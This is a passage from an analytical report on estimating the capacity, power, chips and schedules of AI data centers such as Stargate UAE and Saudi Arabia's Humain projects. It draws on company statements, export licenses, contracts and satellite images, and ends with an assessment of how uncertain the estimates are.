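| UAE-US AI Campus | 5 GW | G42 | American cloud companies and other approved providers | Mostly a plan, and likely to change |
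| Stargate UAE, within the campus | 1 GW | Khazna, for G42 | OpenAI and Oracle | Two buildings seen on an image |
| First phase of Stargate UAE | 200 MW | Khazna, for G42 | OpenAI and Oracle | Under construction, no confirmed opening |

The word "phase" causes much of the confusion. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), Phase 1 is the whole 1 GW data center. In The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025), the 1 GW cluster has five phases, and the first is 200 MW. TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that the first phase of the "UAE-US AI Campus" will open by the end of the year, which a reader who had seen only the Commerce Department's announcement would take to mean the full 1 GW.

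G42 is an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, and Khazna is its subsidiary. G42 (2025) says it is building the cluster "for OpenAI", with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank as partners. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user and G42 as the likely owner of the chips.

It isn't certain that the 200 MW is IT power, although Epoch AI treats it that way. IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026), a text from a commercial newswire, seems to offer a check. It says the partners announced 100,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, and a server rack with 72 of these draws about 140 kilowatts:

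- 100,000 / 72 = about 1,390 racks
- 1,390 × 140 kilowatts = about 195 MW

But The New Arab reported at the launch that the companies hadn't disclosed the number of servers. Someone probably calculated the 100,000 chips from 200 MW and the power per rack, in which case the match between the chip count and the 200 MW isn't independent evidence. If the 200 MW is total facility power and the peak PUE is 1.4, the first phase has only about 143 MW for servers, enough for roughly 72,000 chips.

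### Has the first phase opened?

The partners originally promised that the first 200 MW would go live in 2026. In October 2025 a G42 executive expected this by the end of the year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. The National reported that Khaldoon Al Mubarak told a conference in December 2025 that the first phase would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. Al Mubarak heads Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund that has invested in G42.

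Al Mubarak's date passed without an opening. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported on October 26, 2026 that G42 still expected the first 200 MW to start in 2026 but gave no specific date. Nobody had confirmed an opening by late November, though the looser promise from May 2025 could still be met in the last weeks of the year. An opening ceremony wouldn't show that all 200 MW were running, because developers in the UAE have called a campus operational when only one hall was finished.

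The schedule already looked uncertain in October 2025, when Khazna's chief executive said that "over the next 18 to 24 months" the company would build out the first operational campus. That points to a date between April and October 2027, but the same article in The National says G42 plans delivery in 2026. The chief executive may have meant something larger than the first 200 MW, although this is the second Khazna project with two schedules in one announcement.

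### What Epoch AI observed

Epoch AI has one high-resolution image of the site, from November 16, 2025. Most of the projection comes from elsewhere.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Start of land clearing | June 2025 | Satellite images |
| Buildings under construction | Two, in November 2025 | High-resolution image |
| Power of the first two buildings | 200 MW | Company statements |
| Chips in the first two buildings | Nvidia GB300 | Company statements |
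| Opening of the first two buildings | December 2026 | Comparison with Khazna's Ajman site |
| Eight more buildings | Starting in December 2025 or later | Assumption |
| Full power | 1,000 MW | Company statements |

Only the first two rows are observations. Epoch AI lists the type of cooling as unknown, so its cooling model wasn't used here. The 100 MW per building is just the announced 200 MW divided by two.

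The opening date is more interesting because Epoch AI didn't simply copy it from the developer. In November 2025 the two buildings looked three to six months behind the one in Ajman but were going up faster. They had taken about five months to reach a stage that Ajman had reached seven to ten months after its site was cleared. Ajman's current due date, December 2026, is 16 to 19 months after it reached that stage. If the Abu Dhabi crews stayed that much faster, they would need roughly another 8 to 14 months and finish between late July 2026 and January 2027.

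Epoch AI's December 1 date is near the end of that range, which seems sensible given Khazna's record. The estimate's weakness is that it depends on Ajman's December date, which also comes from Khazna.

### From 200 MW to a gigawatt

The evidence for the remaining 800 MW is much weaker. In November 2025, Epoch AI saw no clear evidence of further buildings. In its optimistic scenario, eight more 100 MW buildings start together in December 2025 and each take a year and a half, "like the first two buildings". The site would then reach 1 GW by the third quarter of 2027. Epoch AI's median estimate, which allows for staggered starts, is January 2028.

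The year and a half is itself a forecast, since the first two buildings hadn't opened. January 2028 is also earlier than the developer's target. Khazna said in October 2025 that it aimed to complete the cluster within three years, or by about October 2028. Finishing nine months early would be unusual, especially with a war in between. If the other eight buildings started only when the first two were due to finish, in December 2026, they would be ready in mid-2028 at the earliest.

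The estimate of computing capacity depends on a further assumption about chips:

- First phase: 253,000 H100e / 200 MW = 1,265 H100e per megawatt
- Everything after that: (2,021,000 − 253,000) / 800 MW = 2,210 H100e per megawatt

So Epoch AI expects the later buildings to get 1.75 times as much computing capacity from each megawatt, which requires a newer generation of chips. If every building used GB300s, the full gigawatt would provide about 1.27 million H100e, 37% less than the projected 2.02 million. It is reasonable to expect newer chips by 2028, but a reader who sees only the projected total might think it follows from the announced power alone.

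### Testing the projection against export licenses

American export licenses are useful to a mapper here because they come from the US government, which has its own reasons to limit the number of chips, rather than from the developer.

The best-known figure is a quota. Under the May 2025 agreement the United States planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE, a fifth of them for G42, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). That is 100,000 chips a year. One GB300 is about 2.5 H100e, so:

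- 100,000 × 2.5 = 250,000 H100e a year
- 2.02 million / 250,000 = about 8 years

One year's quota would fill the first phase almost exactly. But two years' quota would provide only 500,000 H100e by January 2028, a quarter of what Epoch AI projects.

The licenses that followed were smaller than the quota. The first batch, in October 2025, included nothing for G42. In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and the Saudi company Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The approval came with security and reporting conditions. At 2.5 H100e per GB300, G42's limit was 87,500 H100e, or 35% of the first phase. If nothing had changed afterward, a finished 200 MW site would have been about two thirds empty unless another company supplied chips.

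Licenses for American companies are easy to misread. Microsoft had more than 21,000 Nvidia chips in the UAE under licenses from the Biden administration, according to Fortune (2025). In September 2025 it got permission to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, according to The Nightly's *Nvidia stock climbs as US approves chip sale to the UAE*. An A100 has a bit less than a third of an H100's 8-bit speed. If the license measures equivalence by peak speed, it covers about 19,000 H100e, or some 7,600 GB300s. Reading the 60,400 as GB300s would overstate it eightfold. Microsoft uses its chips for its own cloud customers, so none of them belong in an estimate for Stargate UAE.

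Al Mubarak said in December 2025 that the UAE had a "couple of thousand" chips. That count can't include Microsoft's, so he presumably meant those of G42 or other Emirati companies.

### Could anything close the gap?

Later chips could close it, but only if the quota counts chips and not computing power. G42's license from November 2025 was for the *equivalent* of 35,000 GB300s, so faster chips would use it up sooner. The reported 100,000 a year has no such wording. Suppose it really means chips, and G42 receives three years' worth before 2028, the first as GB300s and the other two as something newer. Those 200,000 newer chips would have to supply the remaining 1.77 million H100e:

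- 1,768,000 / 200,000 = about 8.8 H100e per chip
- 800 MW / 200,000 = 4 kilowatts per chip

That is about the 8-bit speed Nvidia advertises for Rubin, the generation after the GB300. The match is close enough that Epoch AI may have assumed something like this, though it could be a coincidence. The timing is a problem for this explanation, because G42 got its first license only in November 2025, for about a third of one year's quota. Washington would have had to issue licenses much faster to grant three full allotments before 2028.

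American companies could also bring chips under their own share, which was up to 400,000 a year if Emirati companies other than G42 got none. Filling the full gigawatt with GB300s would take about 506,000 chips. If G42 supplied 200,000 over two years, Oracle, OpenAI or others would have to send the other 306,000, or 38% of the 800,000 chips in the American share for those years. That is a lot for one site when Microsoft and other cloud companies want chips for theirs, but it is possible. The campus would still be limited to 1.27 million H100e, because a gigawatt can't power any more GB300s.

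A slower schedule that finishes in late 2028, as Khazna planned, would add less than one more year's quota. With GB300s alone, G42 would need until about 2034 to collect 2.02 million H100e.

### The quota stops being a limit

This test became much weaker in July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a rule effective July 10, lets the UAE government, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and a list of American companies receive advanced AI chips without a license. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) mentions Amazon, Apple and xAI among the American companies. *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* (Middle East AI News) adds OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft, so the rule covers both of Stargate UAE's operators.

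In November 2026, Epoch AI's entry still cited the figure of 100,000 chips a year. That figure may remain an informal understanding, because the rule's text describes it as consistent with the May 2025 agreement. But it is no longer a legal limit for these companies, so the gap between 250,000 H100e a year and the projection is no longer a strong reason to doubt the projection.

Some limits remain. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that the ultimate recipient and every end user must be on the approved list, not just the buyer. G42 and Core42 also have to become American companies by April 6, 2027 to keep their status without a new application. (Egan and colleagues give April 10, but the rule's explanatory text and Steptoe, another law firm, give April 6.) Most of the chips for the later buildings would arrive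 after that deadline, which matters if Epoch AI is right that G42 will own them. Oracle or OpenAI could then import them instead, though G42 might still count as an end user.

The rule also makes the site harder to measure, because outsiders could use the quantity on a license as an upper bound on how many chips a company had, and unlicensed shipments provide no such figure. The Commerce Department expects about 50 fewer license applications a year, and those are some of the few official documents that could have tied a quantity of chips to a company in the UAE.

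G42 is currently allowed to import as many chips as it wants, but it still has to get them from Nvidia in competition with every American cloud company.

### Electricity

A gigawatt of servers should leave a mark on a country's electricity statistics, particularly a small country's. IT Business Net assumes a PUE of 1.18, so 200 MW of IT power becomes 236 MW for the whole facility, and 1 GW becomes 1.18 GW. At a more realistic average load of 70%:

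- First phase: 236 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.7 = about 1.4 TWh a year
- Full Stargate UAE: 1,180 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.7 = about 7.2 TWh a year

The UAE's data centers used about 3 TWh in 2025, according to a Wood Mackenzie estimate that IT Business Net cites, and the whole country used 173 TWh. The first phase would therefore raise data center consumption by almost half, which should show up in any decent estimate for the sector. It would add less than 1% to the national total, and higher demand in a hot summer could easily mask that increase.

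IT Business Net calculates the 5 GW campus's electricity demand at up to 30% of the national total. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, puts it at a quarter. The two estimates are compatible if the campus runs at about 84% of its capacity on average.

Wood Mackenzie expected UAE data centers to use just over 6 TWh in 2030, and EWEC, the company that procures Abu Dhabi's electricity, has used a similar figure in its planning. At 70% load, an increase of 3 TWh would support only about 415 MW of new IT power across the entire country. Stargate UAE alone was announced as a gigawatt campus, so either the forecast or the campus's schedule must be wrong.

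IT Business Net argues that the forecast covers ordinary growth, such as racks that banks and telecom companies rent, and leaves out the AI campus. That is plausible and, if correct, means the forecast is not evidence against the campus. However, the article's use of numbers is careless, and at one point it describes 5.2 TWh as more than 6 TWh.

Power plants would be better evidence than forecasts, but only if they serve the campus directly. The Commerce Department's announcement promises nuclear, solar and gas power but names no plant. A new plant that feeds Abu Dhabi's grid could just as well supply homes and desalination, so counting it toward the campus would be a guess. A gas plant or solar field with its own line to the site, like the solar farm connected directly to data centers in Zhongwei, would set a rough limit on the power available. Its turbines or panels would also be visible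 from above long before anyone could count the chips.

### Contractors and money

Contract awards and equipment orders are usually more informative than opening dates, because someone has to pay for the work and equipment. By October 2025, G42 said it had ordered all the equipment with long delivery times and received its first mechanical systems. Al Mubarak said that by December the builders had poured more than 100,000 cubic meters of concrete and more than 5,000 people were working on the site.

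These accounts fit Epoch AI's image of two half-finished buildings, but they all come from connected companies describing their own work. G42 is the developer, Khazna is its subsidiary and Mubadala is an investor. In Ajman, by contrast, an outside contractor published its own account of the project. For Stargate UAE, an award notice with a quantity from a chiller or transformer supplier would be stronger evidence than another figure for concrete.

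The land area is almost useless for estimating capacity. The campus covers 26 square kilometers according to most accounts and 19.2 according to Al Mubarak. At the density of one planned data center park in Zhongwei, 9 MW per hectare, 5 GW would fit on less than 6 square kilometers.

The cost figures don't help much either. IT Business Net gives up to $10 billion for the 1 GW cluster, and Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) gives $30 billion. The lower figure may leave out the chips. Epoch AI calculates its $37.9 billion figure from the power, so it isn't an independent estimate. Neither press figure comes with a breakdown of who pays what or a reference to a loan or bond document. Such a document would be valuable because lenders ask for construction schedules, and a borrower who misleads them can end up in court.

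Under the May 2025 agreement, The Star reports, the UAE was to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar of chips it received, and the timing of further licenses depended partly on those investments. A licensing delay in 2025 was therefore weak evidence that construction was slow.

### Mapping a site during a war

The war that began in February 2026 made data center locations more sensitive in the Gulf than in Inner Mongolia. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and mapped its supposed position. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near an air base that hosts American troops, which Reuters says was not publicly known.

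Data Center Map, a widely used online directory of such sites, decided to withhold coordinates during the conflict. The decision is easy to defend, but it removes one of the few ways to check that two reports describe the same building. A mapper can reduce the harm by publishing a site's capacity and emirate without its exact position, as long as other researchers can get the coordinates privately.

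Satellite companies can also delay or withhold images of a war zone, so a missing image from 2026 doesn't mean that work at a site stopped. It is unclear how much this affected images of Stargate UAE. Epoch AI's only high-resolution image is from three months before the war, and the war can't explain the lack of a newer one in January. Free Sentinel-2 images, where available, could answer the most important open question, because eight new buildings as large as the first two should be obvious on them even if no equipment is visible.

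State-backed companies seem to have kept building the Abu Dhabi campus after taking measures to protect their workers at the height of the war, according to people who spoke to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026).

The plan for the other 4 GW is changing. Six people told Reuters in September 2026 that the UAE was revising the project, and four of them said it would probably become a network of data centers across the country. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned but that the details were "subject to continuous review". The first phase will go ahead at its current site, with added protection. A map that places 5 GW at one point in Abu Dhabi is therefore probably already wrong, and mappers will have to find the replacement sites one by one.

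Officials are also considering underground halls, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data. Their capacity would be as hard to estimate from above as that of Tencent's cave data center in Gui'an. Reuters' sources also mention extra backup power and cooling. If the builders install a large reserve of chillers in case an attack destroys some, counting chillers will overstate a site's capacity.

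## Humain in Saudi Arabia: adding up overlapping deals

The deals that Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, has announced since its launch in May 2025 add up to about 13.2 GW, but builders seem to have firm orders for only about 270 MW of that. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owns 51% of Humain, and the oil company Aramco bought the other 49% in November 2026.

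### A ledger of the announcements

The table lists each announcement at its largest stated size and doesn't remove overlaps. The first Nvidia plan comes from Nvidia, and the second from Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) lists the deals with Amazon, AirTrunk, xAI, and AMD and Cisco. The AMD purchase and the Riyadh and Dammam sites come from RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026*.

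| Date | Partner or site (role) | Announced size and deadline | IT power | Status | May overlap with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Nvidia (chips) | Up to 500 MW by 2030 | 500 MW | Plan, later revised | Later Nvidia plans |
| 2025 | AMD (chips) | $10 billion | 263 MW | Reported as signed | AMD and Cisco |
| 2025 | Amazon (customer) | $5 billion | 132 MW | Partnership | Any site |
| 2025 | AirTrunk (site) | $3 billion | 79 MW | Partnership | Any chip deal |
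| 2025 | Riyadh and Dammam (sites) | 100 MW each by mid-2026 | 200 MW | Construction reported | MIS, Nvidia |
| 2025 | AMD and Cisco (chips) | Up to 1 GW by 2030 | 1,000 MW | Joint venture | AMD |
| November 2025 | Nvidia (chips) | Up to 600,000 chips in three years | 1,200 MW | Plan, partly for the US | Any site |
| November 2025 | xAI (customer) | 500 MW | 500 MW | Framework | Nvidia |
| December 2025 | Center3 (sites) | Up to 1 GW | 1,000 MW | 16.2 MW under contract | Any chip deal |
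| January 2026 | National Infrastructure Fund (lender) | 250 MW | 250 MW | Non-binding framework | MIS, Center3 |
| August 2026 | MIS (builder) | 250 MW | 250 MW | Signed in September | Lender, Nvidia |
| September 2026 | Oxagon (site) | 1.5 GW | 1,500 MW | First 100 MW under construction | Nebius |
| September 2026 | Large campus (site) | 6 GW | 6,000 MW | Early design work | Most other sites |
| October 2026 | Nebius (customer) | Up to 50 MW from late 2027 | 50 MW | Preliminary agreement | Oxagon |
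| October 2026 | Nvidia (chips) | 84 MW by August 2027 | 84 MW | Mostly awaiting final agreements | Earlier Nvidia plans |
| October 2026 | Al-Saad, Riyadh (site) | 100 MW, optionally 200 MW | 200 MW | Out to tender | Any chip deal |

The deals in the ledger add up to twice the 6.6 GW that Humain hopes to have by 2034, according to IT Business Net's *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (2026). So the ledger almost certainly counts a lot of capacity more than once. Few of the deals are binding. In its release on the November 2025 deals, Humain warns that actual results may differ materially from its statements.

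A working megawatt needs chips, a building and a customer, so it can appear in three announcements. Adding up only the chip deals, only the buildings or only the customers avoids most of the overlap. The three named customers, plus an unnamed American company in Nvidia's latest plan, would use about 730 MW. The framework with xAI accounts for more than two thirds of that.

### Converting chips and dollars

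Most of the announcements don't specify whether their megawatts are IT power. The ledger treats them as IT power, which raises the high total. If "100 MW" is a site's total facility power, the site has about 71 MW for servers at a peak PUE of 1.4, and 56 MW at 1.8, the regional average that Alexander cites.

For the 600,000 Nvidia chips, the ledger uses about 2 kilowatts each, the ratio Epoch AI assumes for GB300s at Stargate UAE. Newer chips need more. The October plan has two parts, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026):

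- 14 MW / 6,000 B300s = 2.3 kilowatts per chip
- 70 MW / 21,000 Rubins = 3.3 kilowatts per chip

In Japan, NVIDIA (2026) plans 140 MW of data center capacity for 27,500 Rubins, or 5.1 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, Humain's 21,000 Rubins would need 107 MW instead of 70. The Japanese figure may include cooling and some spare capacity.

Dollar amounts are much harder to convert. The ledger uses Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, which includes the chips. Saudi construction contracts cost far less because they cover only the building and its equipment:

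- MIS: $2.34 billion / 250 MW = $9.4 million per megawatt
- Al-Saad: $1 billion / 100 MW = $10 million per megawatt
- Center3: $200 million / 16.2 MW = $12.3 million per megawatt

AirTrunk's $3 billion could therefore pay for 79 MW with chips or about 300 MW without them. Some of the money in these deals buys equity rather than capacity. IT Business Net describes the xAI deal as 500 MW and $3 billion in equity, and Alexander reports that Saudi Arabia paid $3 billion for a 1.2% stake in xAI. These are very probably the same $3 billion.

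### One building, many announcements

Al Moammar Information Systems (MIS), a listed Saudi technology company, is building data centers for Humain. *MIS signs SAR 1.88 bn deal with HUMAIN* (Ismail, 2026) reports that MIS won the first project in December 2025 and signed the contract in March 2026. Zawya reported the signing and said MIS had won "a similar project" in December, which was almost certainly the same project.

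In October 2026 MIS announced a first work order from Humain for 50 MW, worth more than 148% of MIS's 2025 revenue, according to Akhbaar 24's *MIS Receives First Work Order from Humain for 50 Megawatts*. That comes to 1.88 billion riyals, the value of the March contract, so the order covers the same 50 MW. By then the project had grown to 250 MW, including the original 50. Adding the award, the contract, the work order and the expanded project would give 400 MW for a 250 MW project.

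Reports give four sizes for the data center project at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea in the NEOM development. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that Humain and the developer DataVolt have started on the first 100 MW of a 1.5 GW campus. TradeArabia's *HUMAIN, DataVolt to develop 100MW of NEOM AI Data Center* (2026) describes the same 100 MW as part of a 360 MW data center. The cloud company Nebius may then take up to 50 MW, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). Only the 100 MW should be counted as under construction. DataVolt's budget supports this count. *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (Martin, 2026) puts the data center's cost at $1 billion, about what 100 MW costs elsewhere in Saudi Arabia.

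Other overlaps are guesses. The lender's framework, Center3's first phase and the MIS contract are each 250 MW, and the framework could be financing for either of the other two.

Nvidia's October plan sets aside 50 MW of Rubin chips for the American customer, with a target of June 2027. Oxagon won't open until the fourth quarter of 2027, so those chips must go elsewhere. The first MIS building is also 50 MW, and its 12-month construction contract should end around March 2027. If the chips are for that building, the supplier deal, the customer deal and the construction contract all cover the same 50 MW.

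### What builders have been hired to do

The MIS expansion began as a letter of award in August 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *HUMAIN Project Gets a Boost as Al-Moammar Adds 200 MW* (2026), and MIS signed the agreement in September. Humain then releases the work in separate orders. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that MIS received orders 3 and 4 on October 10, each worth more than 135% of its 2025 revenue and lasting 16 months. The report doesn't give their megawatts, but the contract values do:

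- Whole agreement: 689% of 2025 revenue
- First 50 MW: 148%
- Remaining 200 MW: 689 − 148 = 541%, or about 135% for every 50 MW

Orders 3 and 4 are therefore very probably 50 MW each.

Center3, a subsidiary of the telecom company STC, has announced up to 1 GW with Humain. The first construction contract is for 16.2 MW in Riyadh, with a second phase that would bring the site to 50 MW, according to MEED's *Joint venture wins Riyadh data centre construction deal* (2026). The low total counts only capacity that builders have started or have orders for:

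- MIS orders 1, 3 and 4: 150 MW
- Center3's first phase: 16 MW
- Oxagon's first phase: 100 MW
- Total: about 266 MW

The numbering implies that MIS also has an order 2. If that order is for another 50 MW, the total is 316 MW. Counting the whole MIS agreement gives 366 MW.

Two other procurement records are too early to count. The Al-Saad project in Riyadh was still out to tender in October, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reports that a contractor has won infrastructure work for the 6 GW campus, but on an "early contractor involvement" basis. This usually means the contractor helps with the design before the parties settle the final scope and price.

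MIS has its own incentive to report large figures. Its shares hit a record when it announced the expansion, which is worth about seven times its 2025 revenue, according to El Chmouri and Sazonov (2026), in *Saudi brothers mint billion-dollar fortune from AI boom*. But a listed company takes a legal risk if it misstates a contract, so its filings deserve more trust than a framework announced at an investment forum.

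### Are there enough licensed chips?

Humain's American license from November 2025, like G42's, covers the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. At 2 kilowatts each, these would use about 70 MW, a quarter of the low total. Humain would need more licenses to get enough advanced American chips for even the buildings already on order, unless its customers bring their own.

The October plan alone could exceed that limit. A Rubin has roughly 3.5 times the 8-bit speed of a GB300, so if the license measures equivalence by speed:

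- 21,000 Rubins × 3.5 = 73,500 GB300 equivalents
- Adding 6,000 B300s gives about 79,500

If the American customer imports its 15,000 Rubins under a separate license, Humain's share falls to about 27,000, which fits within its own license. But that would leave room for fewer than half of the 18,000 GB300s in the first Nvidia deal. Humain may also have received more licenses since 2025.

The plan for 600,000 chips is 17 times the number licensed for export, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because chips in the United States don't need an export license. Global AI (2025), a Humain partner, received its first GB300 systems at a data center in New York.

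### What is running in late 2026

At least one Humain cluster is operating. Middle East AI News reports that it uses Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, runs work for the Ministry of Commerce, and is a small fraction of what Humain has committed to build. Its size isn't public, but the license suggests that Humain had well under 70 MW of advanced American chips running.

Some of Humain's capacity is in other companies' buildings. In October 2025, it agreed to rent space for AI clusters from MIS for 51.2 million riyals, according to Argaam's *MIS wins SAR 51.2M project with HUMAIN* (2025). A second hosting contract, in June 2026, was worth more than 30% of MIS's 2025 revenue, according to Mubasher's *MIS, HUMAIN collaborate to boost Saudi tech sector*. That is at least 380 million riyals, over seven times the value of the first contract. Neither report gives a size in megawatts. MIS is also due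 to expand existing data centers by 112 MW for an investment fund, Saudi Data Centres Fund 1, according to Zawya. If Humain's rented clusters are in those buildings, a national map that lists both the clusters and the expansion could count the same capacity twice.

National figures provide another check. Saudi Arabia had 467 MW of data center capacity of all kinds in the first quarter of 2026, only 27 MW more than at the end of 2025, according to ministry figures cited by IT Business Net. Humain's Riyadh and Dammam sites were due to open in the second quarter with up to 100 MW each. Opening both at full size would raise the national total by more than 40%, which should be obvious in later figures.

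As of late 2026, a map should show a small and uncertain amount of operating capacity, about 270 to 320 MW under construction or on order, and 100 MW out to tender. Everything else is only announced, including Humain's target of 3 GW by 2030.

This estimate relies on documents and company statements. Free satellite images could test parts of it, as they did in Ajman. Images of Oxagon should show cleared ground by now, and large buildings well before its planned opening in late 2027. That schedule allows only 13 to 16 months from the reported start of work, which is less time than most data centers take to build. If an image of the Al-Saad site already showed data halls, the tender might be for capacity that Humain had announced under another name.

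### Loans from one state fund to another state company

In November 2026 the state's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend Humain up to 2.5 billion riyals ($667 million), according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Some reports overstate the fund's support. Alexander writes that it "provided" $1.2 billion in January, when the two sides had only signed a non-binding framework, and IT Business Net gives $12 billion, ten times the framework's amount.

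The loan terms are more useful than the total. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293 million is for chips and their installation, for about 25 MW of IT power, and up to $373 million is for substations and power lines that could support 1 GW. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 25 MW is about 12,500 GB300s, or $23,500 of loan per chip. The budget per H200 in the Hubei filing is nearly twice that, so the loan probably covers only part of the cost.

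The planned grid connection is large enough for the 1 GW. IT Business Net reports tenders for a 2,000 MVA supply point, and 1 GW of IT power at a PUE of 1.4 would need about 1,400 MW. But the 1 GW is an upper limit on future capacity, and a mapper who entered it as a data center would overstate the chip loan's 25 MW by a factor of 40.

This loan is weaker evidence that a project is sound than a private loan would be, because the government backs both the lender and the borrower. The fund requires projects to have at least half their capacity under contract or in "advanced negotiation" before the financing closes, but a project could meet that requirement without any signed contracts. Neither side has disclosed the interest rate, the loan term or how much Humain has drawn.

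Humain's owners don't publish the missing information. Alexander notes that no Gulf sovereign wealth fund publishes the size of its individual investments. The PIF's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission cover shares traded in the United States, not Humain. Aramco is listed in Saudi Arabia, so its accounts may eventually show more about Humain's spending, though probably not its capacity in megawatts.

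## What the cases share and how far the estimates can be trusted

Each estimate combines a few observations with assumptions, and the assumptions usually matter more. The last column of the table gives the fact that would change each estimate most.

| Case | Main evidence | What analysts observed | What they assumed | Stated uncertainty | Fact most likely to overturn the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
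| Huawei, Horinger | Cooling equipment | Four finished buildings, three with turning fans | Chip models, 76% rack occupancy | 36,000 to 141,000 H100e (90% interval) | Half the racks are empty or hold ordinary servers |
| VNET, Ulanqab | Cooling equipment | Finished buildings with chillers | Ascend 910Cs, full racks | General factor of 1.4 for power | The chips are H20s |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | Cooling equipment | Six buildings with chillers, some under snow | Nvidia H20s | General factor of 1.4 for power | The chips are much faster than H20s |
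| Xinjiang and Qinghai | Investment approvals, tenders | Large buildings in Yiwu | Developers could get 115,000 banned chips | None | A delivery record for thousands of H100s |
| Zhongwei | Official counts, electricity use | A load of 313.5 MW | Servers use 60 to 80% of capacity | None | Servers use far less than 60% |
| China's total | Official totals, chip sales | Sales by public companies | 16-bit format, volume of smuggling | 193,500 to 1.3 million H100e for smuggling alone | Officials count 8-bit or sparse speeds |
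| Khazna, Ajman | Announcements, free images | A nearly complete roof in November 2025 | The developer's 100 MW | None | A count of the cooling units |
| Stargate UAE | Company statements, one detailed image | Two unfinished buildings | Eight more buildings, newer chips | An optimistic date and a median date | A new image shows no further buildings |
| Humain | Contracts, announcements | Orders for about 270 MW | Which deals overlap | None | Images show no construction at Oxagon |

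The estimates without a stated range are mostly less certain than the one for Horinger.

### Which claims deserve the most trust

The safest claim is that a building exists, because anyone can check it in an image. Claims about construction progress are the next safest, at least until the roof is on. Claims about the chips at the same site can be much weaker. In Yiwu, for example, construction is easy to confirm, but Tom's Hardware found no direct proof of the planned chips.

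Power comes next, and Epoch AI's cooling model usually estimates it to within a factor of 1.4 if the analyst has identified the equipment correctly. The power figure a developer announces is often rounder and supported by less evidence.

Past opening dates are much more reliable than forecasts. Building 5 at Horinger started running between two images taken about three months apart, so its opening date is known to within about three months. Ajman's forecast date, by contrast, moved by 15 months, and Epoch AI notes that Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025.

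Estimates of the chip type are even less reliable. Swapping the assumed chips at VNET's and Alibaba's campuses changes their estimated computing capacity by a factor of 2.9. The user is often the hardest to establish, because a new tenant can move in without any construction outside.

A map should therefore list power and computing capacity separately, and state the assumed chip next to the computing figure. If someone later identifies the chip, readers can correct the computing figure and keep the power figure.

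### How much of Horinger's uncertainty comes from power

Cottier and Bye's interval for Horinger is wider than the cooling model's error alone would make it. The difference roughly shows how much uncertainty comes from the chips and racks.

The factor of 1.4 covers 80% of cases and the published interval covers 90%, so they must be converted to the same coverage before they can be compared. The conversion assumes that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, where an estimate is as likely to be 1.4 times too high as 1.4 times too low.

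- Power alone, 90% of cases: 1.4^(1.645 / 1.282) = a factor of about 1.54
- Published interval: √(141,000 / 36,000) = a factor of about 1.98

Separate errors partly cancel out, so the factors don't simply multiply. Instead, the squares of their logarithms add up:

- Total: (ln 1.98)² = about 0.47
- Power: (ln 1.54)² = about 0.19
- Everything else: 0.47 − 0.19 = 0.28, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.7

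Power therefore accounts for about 40% of the uncertainty, and everything else for 60%.

Splitting the 60% requires a guess about rack occupancy. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the true occupancy of Huawei's buildings, which Epoch AI puts at 76%, is between 50% and 100%. This range extends a factor of 1.41 on either side of its geometric midpoint.

| Source of error | Factor covering 90% of cases | Share of the uncertainty |
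|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.54 | 40% |
| Rack occupancy | 1.41 | 26% |
| Chips and everything else | 1.49 | 34% |

The geometric midpoint of the published interval is about 71,000 H100e. If Huawei published the exact power of its buildings, the interval would only narrow to about 42,000 to 121,000. If it instead published its chip models and rack occupancy, the interval would narrow to about 46,000 to 110,000.

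The published interval also extends further below the central estimate of 81,000 (a factor of 2.25) than above it (a factor of 1.74). This makes sense, because racks taken to be 76% full could hold at most a third more but could easily be much emptier.

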